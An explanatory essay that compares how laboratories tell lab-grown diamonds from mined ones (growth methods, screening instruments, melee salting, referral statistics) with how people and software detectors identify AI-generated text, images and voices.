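# Certifying Origin When Synthetic and Natural Goods Look Alike: Lab-Grown Diamonds and AI-Generated Media

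## Mined and grown diamonds, recorded and generated media

A lab-grown diamond is a real diamond made in a factory rather than mined. AI-generated media are text, images, recordings and videos that software produces in place of a writer, camera or speaker. Both can pass for the older kind, and people often care a great deal which they have. A couple buying a ring may want a stone from the earth, and a bank clerk may move money only because the voice on the phone seems to belong to a customer. The diamond trade has had longer to work on the problem, because factory presses have produced crystals fit for cutting since about 1970. How far its solutions apply to media depends largely on how the diamonds and the media are made.

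### How diamonds grow

Graphite and diamond are both pure carbon. In graphite each atom bonds to three neighbors, which makes flat, weakly stacked sheets. In diamond each atom bonds to four, in a rigid lattice that packs over half as much carbon again into the same space. In nature, carbon needs great pressure to take the denser form. GIA (2024), the Gemological Institute of America, which grades and studies gems, puts the origin of most natural diamonds 150 to 200 kilometers down, under the oldest parts of the continents, at 900 to 1,300 °C. Coal plays no part, despite the popular story. Diamonds crystallize from carbon-bearing fluids that move through the mantle, as GIA's *Diamonds from the Deep* explains. In one such reaction carbon dioxide and methane combine into water and leave their carbon behind as diamond:

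CO₂ + CH₄ → 2H₂O + 2C

A crystal may take thousands or perhaps millions of years to grow this way. It then stays in the hot mantle, in some cases for more than three billion years, until a rare kind of volcanic eruption, a kimberlite, carries it up within hours or days. During its time in the mantle, nitrogen atoms, the most common impurity, start out alone in the lattice, slowly form pairs, and later gather in fours around an empty site. This process takes far longer than any factory run.

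HPHT (high pressure, high temperature) more closely resembles how diamonds form in nature than the other factory method does. A press squeezes a small cell that holds graphite, a metal such as iron, and a diamond seed. *Synthesis of Diamonds and Their Identification* (D'Haenens-Johansson, Butler and Katrusha, 2022) gives the typical conditions as 5 to 6 gigapascals (50,000 to 60,000 times atmospheric pressure) and 1,300 to 1,600 °C. The metal melts and dissolves the carbon. Operators keep the graphite about 20 to 50 °C hotter than the seed, so carbon moves through the melt toward the cooler end. The metal there cannot keep all of it dissolved, and the surplus crystallizes on the seed. Turning graphite into diamond without the metal takes more than twice the pressure and tends to produce tiny crystals.

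For a long time growers considered 1 to 2 milligrams an hour normal for a good HPHT crystal. At that rate, a one-carat (200-milligram) crystal took roughly four to eight days. Katrusha's team later reached 45 milligrams an hour on very large stones. Cutting then wastes much of the crystal. One 32-carat rough diamond yielded a 10-carat gem.

Chemical vapor deposition (CVD) grows diamond under conditions very unlike those underground. Growers place thin diamond plates in a chamber and let in hydrogen with a little methane or another hydrocarbon, typically at 20 to 500 millibars, which is at most half the pressure of ordinary air. Microwaves turn the gas into a plasma, while the surface of the plates stays between 600 and 1,200 °C. Graphite is the stable form of carbon under these conditions, but hydrogen lets diamond grow. Hydrogen atoms bond to the carbon atoms at the surface and keep them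 from rearranging into graphite. Occasionally a free hydrogen atom pulls one of these hydrogen atoms away, and a fragment of methane can bond to the open site and join the lattice. Hydrogen also converts stray graphite-like carbon on the surface into diamond.

*Observations on CVD-Grown Synthetic Diamonds* (2016) reports growth rates of up to 0.2 millimeters an hour. In practice, a batch takes three or four weeks, according to GIA's *Gem-Quality Lab-Grown Diamonds*, because technicians stop every few days to polish off carbon that has not formed diamond. Many of the crystals come out brown, so the makers heat them under high pressure to remove the color.

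A diamond grown in a press or a chamber is carbon in the diamond lattice, as hard and as brilliant as a mined stone. Cubic zirconia and moissanite look like diamond but consist of other substances, and a jeweler can identify cubic zirconia in seconds with a thermal pen. Welbourn, Cooper and Spear (1996), in *De Beers Verification Instruments*, wanted an instrument that would separate grown diamonds from mined ones just as easily. They worked for De Beers, a mining company with good reason to build one, but concluded that it was not feasible because grown stones "are still diamonds physically and chemically" and differ from mined ones only in subtle impurities and growth patterns. American regulators later adopted the same description. The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018), which advise sellers on how to avoid deceiving customers,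 no longer include the word "natural" in their definition of a diamond.

### Fifty years from the first gems to mass supply

General Electric was the first to announce factory-made diamonds, in 1955. Union Carbide had made them in 1952 and the Swedish company ASEA in 1953, but both published later. All of these diamonds were far too small for jewelry. In 1970 General Electric grew crystals large and clean enough to cut, and Koivula and Fryer (1984), in *Identifying Gem-Quality Synthetic Diamonds*, examined eight of them. A crystal 5 millimeters across, enough for a half-carat gem, took at least a week to grow in the press. The company never released any of the stones to the gem trade.

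Japan's Sumitomo Electric began selling grown diamond crystals in 1985. In *The Gemological Properties of the Sumitomo Gem-Quality Synthetic Yellow Diamonds*, Shigley, Fritsch and colleagues (1986) described deep yellow crystals of up to 2 carats, sold only for industrial use. De Beers followed with a similar industrial product in 1987. The yellow came from nitrogen in air trapped in the growth cell. Additives can absorb the nitrogen, but they also disturb the crystal's growth, so colorless stones came late. As of 1996, Welbourn and colleagues knew of only 100 near-colorless grown crystals that had reached the gem market. All had appeared at one Las Vegas trade show, and most were too flawed or misshapen to polish.

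GIA received its first faceted CVD stone in 2003. Limited commercial production of better CVD stones began after 2008, but colorless ones weren't available in quantity until about 2020. D'Haenens-Johansson and colleagues cite market estimates that lab-grown stones rose from under 1.5% of the diamond jewelry market in 2018 to between 5% and 8% in 2021.

The diamond trade had about half a century between the first lab-grown crystal that could be cut and the mass-market product, and De Beers had testing instruments ready more than twenty years before the trade urgently needed them. Generated media developed much faster. Text-to-image programs and chatbots went from research demonstrations to everyday use in a few years, and most tools for marking or checking their output came later.

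### How AI makes text, images and voices

A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that its developers have fitted to an enormous body of writing. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "the stone weighs two," a model might give "carats" a probability of 80% and "grams" 5%. A program picks a token, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because of this randomness, the same request can bring different answers. Developers also train the model on sample answers and on ratings of its output, so that the text it produces reads as a reply to the request rather than a continuation of it.

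Many image generators use diffusion. Developers add random noise to a vast number of captioned pictures and train a network to estimate the noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, guided by the user's description. Other generators build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. To clone a voice, developers first train a system on recordings of many speakers. The system then computes a numerical description of one person's voice from a sample that may last only seconds, and can produce audio of any text in that voice.

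A natural diamond is one that grew in the earth, but the natural counterpart of generated media depends on the medium. For text, it is something a person wrote; for a realistic image, a picture a camera captured of an actual scene; and for a voice, speech from the person the listener seems to hear. The condition for voice is stricter than "no AI," because a human impressionist who calls a bank posing as a customer fails it without using any software. A natural origin also does not make the content true, since people write lies and photographers stage scenes.

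Many cases are mixed. Recent phones merge several exposures and sharpen the result before the owner sees a photograph, and the owner may then use an AI tool to remove a passer-by. A student may draft an essay and have a chatbot polish it, or polish a chatbot's draft. A diamond grower can put a mined stone in a CVD chamber and deposit a new layer on it, but a laboratory can find the boundary between the old crystal and the new. A paragraph that a person and a chatbot have rewritten in turn has no such boundary, so its authorship may be a matter of degree.

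### What "indistinguishable" can mean

People use the word in three senses, and arguments about origin go wrong when they slide from one to another.

Good-quality lab-grown diamonds now look the same to the eye as mined ones, and AI-generated text, images and voices are often indistinguishable by eye or ear from human writing and from recorded images and voices.

Mined and grown diamonds may also be indistinguishable with the usual instruments, depending on who examines them and when. Koivula and Fryer could identify General Electric's stones with conventional gemological tests, including ultraviolet lamps, a microscope and a meter for electrical conductivity. Stones grown by chemical vapor deposition (CVD) were harder to identify. *Gem-Quality Synthetic Diamonds Grown by a Chemical Vapor Deposition (CVD) Method* (Wang, Moses and colleagues, 2003) found that standard techniques usually could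 not separate them from mined diamonds, but that a laboratory with specialized imaging and spectroscopy could identify every one it examined.

In the strongest sense, "indistinguishable" means that no possible test could tell a grown diamond from a mined one, and past laboratory successes cannot rule that out for the future. Wang and colleagues knew where their stones came from, but a grown diamond of unknown origin that passed as mined on every test would be recorded as mined, and nobody would count the error. A better reason for confidence is that a few weeks of growth and millions of years in the mantle leave lasting physical differences in the crystal. Even that has limits, since D'Haenens-Johansson and colleagues note that heating a CVD stone to high temperatures after growth can produce some of the nitrogen groupings common in natural ones.

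Human-written and AI-generated text can be identical. A person can type "Thank you, I'll be there at noon," and a chatbot can produce the same characters, so any test that examines only the characters must return the same verdict for both. Exact matches are very unlikely in long passages, and software can estimate whether the wording is more typical of a model or of a person. But the estimate is only a probability, and it shifts as new models appear and writers pick up their phrasing.

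### Four ways to establish origin

Someone who wants to know where a stone or a file came from can examine it or rely on outside information. In practice, there are four ways to do this.

| Way | For a diamond | For a text, image or recording |
|---|---|---|
| Test the object | A laboratory looks for traces of how the crystal grew | An AI detector, software that judges from the content alone |
| Rely on a mark or report | A grading report, or an inscription on the stone's edge | A watermark (a hidden signal that software can recognize) or a label that people can see or hear |
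| Follow a record | A chain of custody, showing who held the stone from mine to buyer | A signed record of how a device or program made and edited the file |
| Trust the person who vouches | The word of the jeweler | The word of the author, publisher or caller |

These methods depend on one another more than the table suggests. A grading report is of little use unless a competent laboratory tested the stone, and a chain of custody starts with someone's statement about what came out of the ground. The methods also establish different facts. A test can show that a diamond is natural, but GIA warns that it may be impossible to identify the country or mine from the stone itself, because diamonds from distant places formed under much the same conditions. A buyer who cares about the mine therefore needs a record. Similarly, a detector that correctly finds no AI-generated text in a letter does not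 show which person wrote it.

How well each method works for media depends mainly on one physical difference between media and diamonds. A diamond is a single object, and the traces of its growth run all the way through it. A cutter can polish away an inscription, but removing the growth traces would destroy the gem. The owner can also have the stone retested in ten years with better instruments.

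A perfect copy of a file has every bit of the original, so nothing in the two files shows which came first. Changing a file is almost as easy as copying it. Anyone can paraphrase a text, take a screenshot of a photograph or play a recording through a loudspeaker and record it again, and the new file may carry weaker traces of the first maker or none. A photograph has something like a diamond's growth pattern, because small irregularities in a camera's sensor leave a faint pattern in its pictures. But software can erase or imitate that pattern because it is stored as numbers, whereas altering the nitrogen inside a diamond takes extreme heat.

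Because digital files can be copied exactly, they allow a check that gemologists don't have. If a news agency keeps the original file of a photograph, anyone with access to it can compare it bit by bit with a circulating copy to see whether the two are identical.

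## Telling a grown diamond from a mined one

A well-equipped laboratory can tell a grown diamond from a mined one, but the conclusive tests are slow and most stones don't need them. Laboratories begin with a quick screening for nitrogen that has spent a very long time in the mantle. They class stones that show it as mined and test the rest to determine how the crystal grew. De Beers built DiamondSure for screening and DiamondView for identification, and Welbourn and colleagues described both instruments in 1996. De Beers was still selling them in the 2020s.

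### Screening for clustered nitrogen

Most mined diamonds contain nitrogen, whose atoms gathered into clusters while the diamonds were in the mantle. In one kind of cluster, three nitrogen atoms surround an empty site in the lattice. This cluster absorbs violet light at 415 nanometers (nm, billionths of a meter) because that light has the right energy to lift the cluster's electrons to a higher state. White light passing through such a stone therefore comes out with a narrow dip in its spectrum at 415 nm.

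DiamondSure tests for that dip. An operator sets the stone's large top facet on the tip of an optical fiber and presses a button. Light travels up the fiber, reflects inside the stone and comes back, and the instrument measures how the returning light's brightness varies with wavelength around 415 nm. It can easily detect a dip that removes about 7% of the light. After roughly four seconds, the display reads either "pass" or "refer for further tests."

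A pass means that the instrument found evidence of a natural origin. A referral means only that it found none. If the stone sits crooked on the probe and the light never enters it, the instrument refers it, so a clumsy operator creates extra work but shouldn't let a grown stone through. The test also doesn't depend on recognizing a particular way of growing diamonds. That helped when CVD gems arrived years later, since they lack the clusters too. (AI detectors have no such proof of a human origin to look for.)

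Many other screening devices sort stones by type, which an infrared spectrometer can measure directly. The great majority of mined diamonds are type Ia, with clustered nitrogen, and only 1 to 2% are type II, with no nitrogen that infrared light can detect. Colorless grown diamonds are all type II, because growers must keep out the nitrogen that would turn them yellow. Type II stones let through short-wave ultraviolet light that type Ia stones absorb, so a simple device can estimate the type without an infrared spectrometer.

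In the last phase of development, De Beers staff tried DiamondSure on 1,808 mined diamonds at the company's London sales offices. On average, it referred 4.3% of them for further testing. Screening saves the least work on the most colorless stones, which are among the most valuable, because DiamondSure refers a far higher share of them. In a separate test of 20 diamonds with the top color grade, D, it passed 8 and referred 12.

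The team also tested 98 grown stones that De Beers had made for research, 45 of them near-colorless. They ran each stone ten times on each of two instruments, and all 1,960 tests ended in a referral. The repetition shows that the instruments gave stable results, but the sample was still narrow because all 98 stones came from one company's HPHT program. The team also tested some Russian HPHT stones, with the same result.

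A grower could in theory produce the missing line by heating the stone. At high enough temperatures nitrogen atoms move through the lattice, and by 1978 researchers had shown that heat could form the 415 nm clusters in grown diamonds. This took about 2,350 °C, and about 85 kilobars of pressure to stop the diamond from turning into graphite, roughly one and a half times the pressure used for HPHT growth. These conditions quickly wear out the press's expensive tungsten carbide parts, badly damage the diamond's surface, and may well crack the stone. Welbourn and colleagues judged in 1996 that the treatment made no commercial sense. It also works only on stones that contain nitrogen, so it offers little to growers of colorless diamonds.

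### Reading how the crystal grew

Most referred stones in an ordinary parcel turn out to be mined, so the next test has to find positive evidence of either origin. DiamondView illuminates the stone with ultraviolet light at wavelengths below 230 nm. This light makes practically every diamond fluoresce, or give off visible light, even if it stays dark under a jeweler's lamp. Diamond absorbs these wavelengths so strongly that the glow comes from a thin layer at the surface, which gives the camera a sharp image. The glow varies with the impurities and flaws in each part of the stone, and their arrangement depends on how the crystal grew.

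Mined diamonds grew mainly as octahedra, shapes with eight triangular faces. Conditions in the mantle changed as they grew, so successive layers took up different impurities. In a polished stone, these layers appear as nested bands, usually blue, that look like tree rings.

An HPHT crystal grows both cube and octahedral faces, often with a few smaller faces between them. Atoms are arranged differently on each kind of face, so the faces take up impurities at different rates. At typical temperatures, the octahedral faces absorb about twice as much nitrogen as the cube faces. As the crystal grows outward, each face leaves behind a wedge of material with its own chemistry, called a growth sector. In a stone whose top facet is parallel to a cube face, DiamondView shows a central sector surrounded by others in a cross-like pattern. Some of the smaller faces have never appeared as flat growth faces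 in mined diamonds, so their sectors are strong evidence that a stone was grown in a press.

CVD diamond grows in one direction from a flat plate, and it often glows orange because single nitrogen atoms sit next to empty sites in the lattice. A band forms where the amount of nitrogen changes, either because technicians interrupted the growth or because conditions in the chamber changed. Finer lines form inside the bands because the surface advances in tiny steps whose flat parts and edges take up impurities differently. Dislocations, which are flaws in the lattice, run upward through the bands and glow blue.

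*CVD Synthetic Fashioned to Imitate a Rough Natural Diamond* (Davies, Firat and colleagues, 2026) describes these features in a 6.87-carat stone that somebody had shaped to resemble an uncut mined crystal. The De Beers scientists who examined it knew of no earlier CVD stone made to look like that. Once they had measured the stone's type, its shape was also a clue, because mined diamonds that form good octahedra are almost always type Ia and this one was type II. They could think of no motive except deceit, since cutting the block into this shape wastes material that would have gone into a larger polished gem. Every screening instrument they tried correctly referred the stone for further testing, and DiamondView identified it as synthetic.

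Laboratories also look for chemical traces of the equipment used to grow a diamond. In photoluminescence spectroscopy, a technician shines a laser on the diamond and records the wavelengths of light it gives off, usually after cooling it to −196 °C, which sharpens the signals. A line at 737 nm comes from silicon combined with an empty site in the lattice. CVD chambers often have quartz windows, and the plasma wears away some of their silicon, which ends up in the crystal. Mined diamonds only occasionally contain the silicon defect.

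A laser aimed at a single spot can miss a trace impurity that is unevenly distributed. Photoluminescence mapping collects thousands of spectra across the stone in under ten minutes, each from an area that can be just a few thousandths of a millimeter wide. The map also shows how the stone grew. In a CVD stone, the amount of silicon may change abruptly where growth stopped and restarted. In an HPHT stone, silicon appears only in the octahedral sectors.

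Near-colorless HPHT diamonds also tend to phosphoresce, which means they keep glowing after the ultraviolet lamp is turned off. This requires boron and isolated nitrogen atoms, and HPHT stones can have plenty of both. Ultraviolet light moves electrons from the boron to the nitrogen, and the electrons release light as they return, some only after seconds or minutes. Mined diamonds of good color usually phosphoresce weakly and briefly, if at all.

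A mined diamond can show signs associated with lab growth. GIA's Dubai laboratory examined a 2.50-carat D-color diamond that glowed blue for more than a minute. Its spectrum showed weak traces of nickel, a metal that growers use in high-pressure, high-temperature (HPHT) presses. Chan and Pradhan (2025), in *Diamond Showing Transient Type IIb Responses*, nevertheless identified it as mined, because DiamondView images showed none of the growth sectors of an HPHT stone and infrared testing detected a little clustered nitrogen. A tester who relied on the glow alone could have misidentified this valuable stone as lab-grown.

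### Growers remove the evidence, mostly by improving the product

Growers want large, clean, colorless crystals, and many of the impurities that show a diamond was grown also harm its appearance. Better growing methods therefore tend to weaken the evidence of a diamond's origin, even when nobody is trying to deceive a laboratory.

GIA has found that the silicon line in CVD diamonds has weakened markedly over the years, and more stones now show little or none of it. Nickel can also be missing from HPHT stones. *One Natural Melee Diamond Found in Large Batch of HPHT Synthetic Melee*, a 2018 GIA laboratory note, describes more than a thousand HPHT stones, most without detectable nickel. The laboratory identified them by their growth patterns and strong phosphorescence instead.

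Growth patterns have become harder to read in some stones. Plasmability, a company in Texas, grows CVD crystals up to 9 millimeters thick without stopping, so they lack the usual bands. GIA examined several hundred of these crystals under deep ultraviolet light and still found the orange glow and the blue dislocations. But it has also seen CVD stones whose fluorescence closely resembles that of mined type II diamonds. For some of these it had to use cathodoluminescence, which makes the stone glow with a beam of electrons instead of ultraviolet light. Older cathodoluminescence instruments took several minutes per stone to pump out the air, so De Beers designed DiamondView to work without a vacuum. Phosphorescence has also become less reliable, because treatment after growth can weaken or remove it.

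A mined diamond with a grown layer on top presents a different problem because its evidence of natural origin is real. Makers have added such layers to increase a stone's weight or change its color. In one very small gem, the grown part made up 64% of the finished weight. If the mined part is type Ia, a screening instrument can detect its clustered nitrogen and pass the whole stone as natural. When researchers tested colorless layers on colorless type Ia diamonds, the stones passed three standard kinds of screening, but deep ultraviolet imaging and photoluminescence revealed the layer. *CVD Layer Grown on Natural Diamond* (Ardon and McElhenny, 2019) describes an earlier case in which the boundary between the darker blue mined stone and the greenish blue grown layer was visible from the side.

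Laboratories have documented only a few of these stones, and colorless layers currently bring little profit. These stones matter because they are exceptions to the rule that fast screening relies on, which is that a stone with clustered nitrogen needs no further testing.

GIA maintains that a combination of tests can still establish whether a diamond is natural or grown, but that no single feature is enough. The published cases support this, because when one sign of a stone's origin disappeared, another remained. They can't include a grown diamond that passed every test, since it would have been taken for natural, but imitating every sign at once seems difficult.

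JCK's *Undisclosed lab-grown diamonds are out there* describes a cycle in which growers improve their technology and detection later catches up. This description fits laboratories better than jewelers' shops. The conventional tools that were enough to identify General Electric's stones often fail on a good CVD stone, so a jeweler now has to buy a screening machine or pay a laboratory. Detection has kept up through more numerous and more expensive tests. The added cost is easy to justify for a large diamond, but many stones are worth less than a thorough examination costs.

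### Grown stones in mined parcels, and the reverse

In the spring of 2012, the International Gemological Institute (IGI), a grading laboratory, found more than 600 undisclosed CVD diamonds among stones sent to its Antwerp and Mumbai offices. *Hundreds of Undisclosed Lab-Made Diamonds Detected, Fears Many More Are Circulating* (Golan, 2012) reports that they were in a parcel of about 1,000. Most weighed 0.30 to 0.70 carats and had good color and clarity. According to JCK's *Undisclosed Synthetic Diamonds Appearing on Market*, the dealer who submitted them had paid the price of mined stones and didn't know they were lab-grown. IGI's co-chief executive, Roland Lorie, said they looked like regular goods.

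All of the grown stones were type II. Among 1,000 mined diamonds, one would expect perhaps 10 or 20 of that type, so several hundred in one parcel would have been suspicious even before anyone identified a single stone as grown. De Beers's sales arm advised the trade to watch for unusually high proportions of type II stones. This check works well against large-scale substitution but much less well against a few grown stones in a large parcel, because they hardly change the proportion.

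Slipping a few grown stones into a mined parcel, which the trade calls "salting," is common with melee, the very small diamonds that manufacturers set by the dozen around a larger stone. Diamonds below about 0.23 carats seldom come with individual grading reports. They are awkward to handle, and a tiny one can take two or three times as long to analyze as a half-carat stone. JCK noted that screening melee can cost more than the stones are worth.

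*Screening of HPHT Synthetic Melee With Natural Diamonds* (Petriska Balov and Johnson, 2016) describes a parcel of 3,005 melee diamonds, weighing 70.56 carats in total, that GIA's New York laboratory screened in August 2016. The automatic machine passed 2,969 stones and held back 36. Photoluminescence and other methods cleared 12 of these. Infrared spectroscopy, more photoluminescence and fluorescence imaging showed that three of the remaining 24 were HPHT-grown.

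Other parcels contained far more grown stones. National Jeweler's *GIA Detects 101 Undisclosed Synthetics in Melee Parcel* reports that in early 2017 GIA's Mumbai laboratory found 101 grown stones, all made by CVD, in a parcel of 323. The 2018 laboratory note mentioned above describes a parcel of 1,102 stones, of which 1,092 were HPHT-grown, one was mined and nine fell outside the limits of the screening service.

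Nobody knows how common undisclosed mixing is, because laboratories see only what clients send them, and clients have more reason to send parcels they distrust. In Rapaport's 2024 article *Detecting Lab-Grown Diamonds That Deceive*, IGI's chief executive, Tehmasp Printer, said that 95% of parcels had been contaminated ten years earlier and that the figure had since fallen to 0.5%. Guy Borenstein of Stuller, a large American jewelry manufacturer, said in the same article that his company still caught undisclosed stones every day. Both statements could be true, since Stuller tests more than 5 million diamonds a year, but neither comes with a published count.

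Mined stones also turn up among grown ones. Azar (2021), who runs the laboratory company Gemological Science International (GSI), wrote that her staff had repeatedly found mined melee in lab-grown diamond jewelry in the preceding months. Rapaport reported that GSI later launched a service to test for it. By 2024, Angelo Palmieri of another laboratory, GCAL by Sarine, was finding mined stones in lab-grown jewelry as often as grown stones in mined-diamond jewelry, usually one per piece.

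In 2012 lab-grown diamonds sold for 50 to 65% less than similar mined ones, so a seller who added mined stones to a grown parcel would lose money. Carelessness is a better explanation for that kind of mixing, and it probably accounts for some of the grown stones in mined parcels too. It can't easily explain every case, because a factory doesn't accidentally shape a CVD block like a mined crystal, and in *HPHT Processed Diamonds with Counterfeit Inscriptions* (2025) GIA reported grown stones with forged inscriptions. But when a laboratory finds three grown stones in a parcel, the tests don't show whether somebody put them there on purpose.

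### Finding three stones among 3,005

The New York parcel, which held 3,002 mined stones and three grown ones, shows why the referral rate matters. If a screening machine correctly refers all three grown stones, the amount of further work depends almost entirely on how many mined stones it also refers.

At DiamondSure's 1996 rate of 4.3%, that would be about 129. DiamondSure doesn't take stones this small, so the rate is only an example. According to Mining Weekly's *De Beers' diamonds receive Assure approval*, two newer De Beers models referred less than 0.75% of mined stones in independent tests in 2019, which would mean at most about 23 here. GIA's machine held back 33 mined stones from the actual parcel, or 1.1%. National Jeweler's *The State of the Diamond Industry* (2017) mentions rates approaching 10% for some products.

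| Share of mined stones referred | Mined stones referred | Grown stones among all those referred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 23 | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| 1.1% (GIA's actual result) | 33 | 3 of 36 (8%) |
| 4.3% | 129 | 3 of 132 (2%) |
| 10% | 300 | 3 of 303 (1%) |

In every row, most referred stones are mined. A dealer who treated referral as proof that a stone was grown would discard 129 mined diamonds along with the 3 grown ones in the third row. The machine is still useful because it reduces 3,005 stones to 132 that need a proper examination. In a parcel like the one from Mumbai, where almost a third of the stones were grown, referring 4.3% of the mined stones would add only about 10 to the 101 grown ones. About nine in ten stones referred by the same machine would then be grown.

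A dealer might prefer to test a sample, but this works poorly when the grown stones are few. If the dealer picks *n* stones at random, each grown stone has a chance of *n*/3,005 of being among them. The chance that the sample misses all three is therefore about

(1 − *n*/3,005)³

A sample of 100 stones has only about a 10% chance of including a grown one, and a sample of 500 about 42%. For a 95% chance, the expression has to fall to 0.05, which requires an *n* of about 1,900, or nearly two-thirds of the parcel. Even then, the dealer may find just one of the three. In the Mumbai parcel, by contrast, eight random stones would have been enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one grown stone.

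Sampling can thus expose a parcel that is largely grown, but finding every grown stone requires testing them all. Automatic machines have made that practical. GIA's handles 1,800 to 2,000 stones an hour, so a parcel of 3,005 takes about an hour and a half. De Beers's first melee screener, from 2014, cost about $80,000. Its 2017 successor cost $45,000 and tests up to 3,600 stones an hour, according to National Jeweler's *These Are the Lab-Grown Detection Devices Retailers Need* (2018). In September 2026, De Beers introduced a faster version of a different screener, SynthDetect, which tests a whole tray of stones or jewelry in under five minutes.

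American rules allow no undisclosed grown stones, but JCK describes a supplier who was caught selling undisclosed grown melee and replied that the industry tolerated 1 to 2%. That rate would have allowed 30 to 60 grown stones in the New York parcel.

### How far the instruments' test results go

The calculation assumed that the machine refers every grown stone. Buyers can check that assumption against the test results for diamond screening instruments that the ASSURE program has published since 2019. An outside laboratory runs each instrument on diamonds of known origin. According to the Natural Diamond Council's *What is the ASSURE Program?*, the sample is deliberately difficult and includes grown stones that aren't yet on the market. Since 2022 a novice with only the manufacturer's standard training has operated the instruments, which is closer to shop use than a test by the manufacturer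 would be.

None of the four instruments De Beers entered in 2019 passed a grown stone as mined, and a newer, cheaper model did equally well in 2025. The Natural Diamond Council's *DiamondProof* reports three runs on 350 mined diamonds, 100 grown ones and 50 imitations, with no missed synthetics and a referral rate of 5.1%. On a second set of even smaller stones, it again missed none and the rate was 3.8%. The Council's *DiamondSure* reports that the DiamondSure instrument, by then more than 25 years old, also missed none and referred 5.3%. That rate is slightly higher than in De Beers's own trial, though the sample was harder.

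An instrument that misses 3% of grown diamonds would still have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of catching 100 in a row. A test with zero misses among 100 stones therefore can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 3% with the usual 95% confidence. Running the same 100 stones three times doesn't help much, because an instrument that identifies a stone correctly once will probably do so again. At a 3% miss rate, the instrument would most likely still catch all three grown stones in the New York parcel, but it would miss about 33 of the 1,092 in the 2018 parcel.

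The true rate may well be lower, because the sample is meant to be harder than what jewelers usually see. Colorless grown stones also lack clustered nitrogen, which is a physical reason to expect few misses. But the figure applies only to the kinds of stones in the sample. The published descriptions list mined diamonds, grown diamonds and imitations, with no separate category for mined stones with a grown layer, the kind most likely to pass. New growing methods can also make an old result less relevant.

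DiamondView's results contain a different kind of error. The Natural Diamond Council's *DiamondView* lists a miss rate of zero, a referral rate of zero and an accuracy of 99.6% on mined stones. Since the operator referred none of the mined stones, the other 0.4%, or about one in 250, must have been wrongly declared grown. A screening instrument avoids this error because it never declares a stone grown, whereas DiamondView's operator reads an image and gives a verdict. The council notes that rare cases need additional measurements, which matter to the owner of a mined diamond worth thousands of dollars.

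The program's backers also have a stake in its results. The Diamond Producers Association, a group of mining companies, started it with the retailer Signet Jewelers, and De Beers contributed to it while entering its own instruments. The Natural Diamond Council, which now runs it, exists to promote mined diamonds. An independent company, UL, carried out the first round of tests. Mining companies have good reason to want strict tests, because every missed synthetic competes with their product at the full price of a mined stone, but they have just as much reason to assure the public that nothing gets through. A larger trial, with stones chosen by a laboratory that sells neither mined diamonds nor testing machines, would be better evidence than another result of zero out of 100.

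## Telling AI-generated text, images and voices from human ones

People who judge only by eye or ear are usually poor at identifying AI-generated media, although they do better with voices than with text. Software can do much better, and the best AI detectors now make very few errors on text written entirely by AI. Detectors lose accuracy when someone has edited or compressed the material, or made it with an unfamiliar model.

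### Text

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated content from human work. Of the 24 estimates for text, only 2 were clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. This count somewhat understates readers' ability, because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of people in each study, regardless of how many texts each person judged. Studies with few people could therefore hardly produce a result clearly above 50%. For example, two people who rated applications to a physical therapy program identified AI-generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their results were not counted as better than chance.

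Larger groups of ordinary readers still did badly. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six earlier experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether AI had written short self-descriptions and were right 50 to 52% of the time. In one of the better results in Ramos's review, 576 Hungarian readers correctly judged 66% of narrative texts. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that 1,054 people could not pick out machine-written news. This is weak evidence because about 98% of the items were machine-written, and the paper reports only 2,318 judgments, far too few for its reported median of 12 items per person.

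Readers are better at recognizing AI-generated text when they have a reason to suspect it. In an experiment with 21 women, those warned that their chat partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, against 52% for the others. People who use language models for writing every day can also identify AI-generated nonfiction with high accuracy, and they can point to the phrases that gave it away, which most readers don't know to look for.

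AI detectors measure such habits across a whole text. One kind uses a language model to check how predictable each word is, because chatbots tend to choose likelier words than people do. Another kind is a neural network trained on many human and AI-generated texts to separate them by their wording. A general-purpose chatbot can also serve as a detector if someone asks it who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested this and had the models explain their verdicts. In these explanations, hedged claims counted as a sign of AI prose, explicitly stated morals as a sign of AI ideas, and precise factual detail as a sign of a human author.

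The test covered 36,427 documents, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, caught 97% of the texts that were entirely AI-generated and flagged none of 9,687 English texts written by people. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97% and flagged one human text. One of the researchers works for Pangram. Most of the documents were public, so the detectors may have trained on them, but on 200 stories newer than the detectors' training data, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the other fiction.

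A smaller test with no such tie to the company had the same result. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero correctly sorted 200 human texts and 200 from recent OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. Some products are less accurate. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tested seven detectors, scoring Pangram 0.982 and GPTZero 0.909 out of 1. Originality.ai, another commercial product, caught more AI text than some of the others but raised more false alarms. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reported that its false-alarm rate on Arabic articles was 8%.

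Detection is much less accurate on texts that mix human and AI work, as many real texts do. When an AI had written up or polished a person's ideas, the leading models in Desai's test classified the prose as AI-written only 77 to 81% of the time. Part of the difficulty is deciding what should count as AI-written. The benchmarks apply that label to any text that has passed through a language model, even if the model changed only about 2% of the words.

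In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested heavier rewriting. They took 4,000 scientific abstracts published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT, and had 23 language models reduce each one to its key points and write it up again. The detector Pangram (version 3.3.2, since retired) flagged 1 of 5,000 unaltered human abstracts as AI-generated. The share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a recent Meta model. Four free detectors missed more than two-thirds of every model's rewrites.

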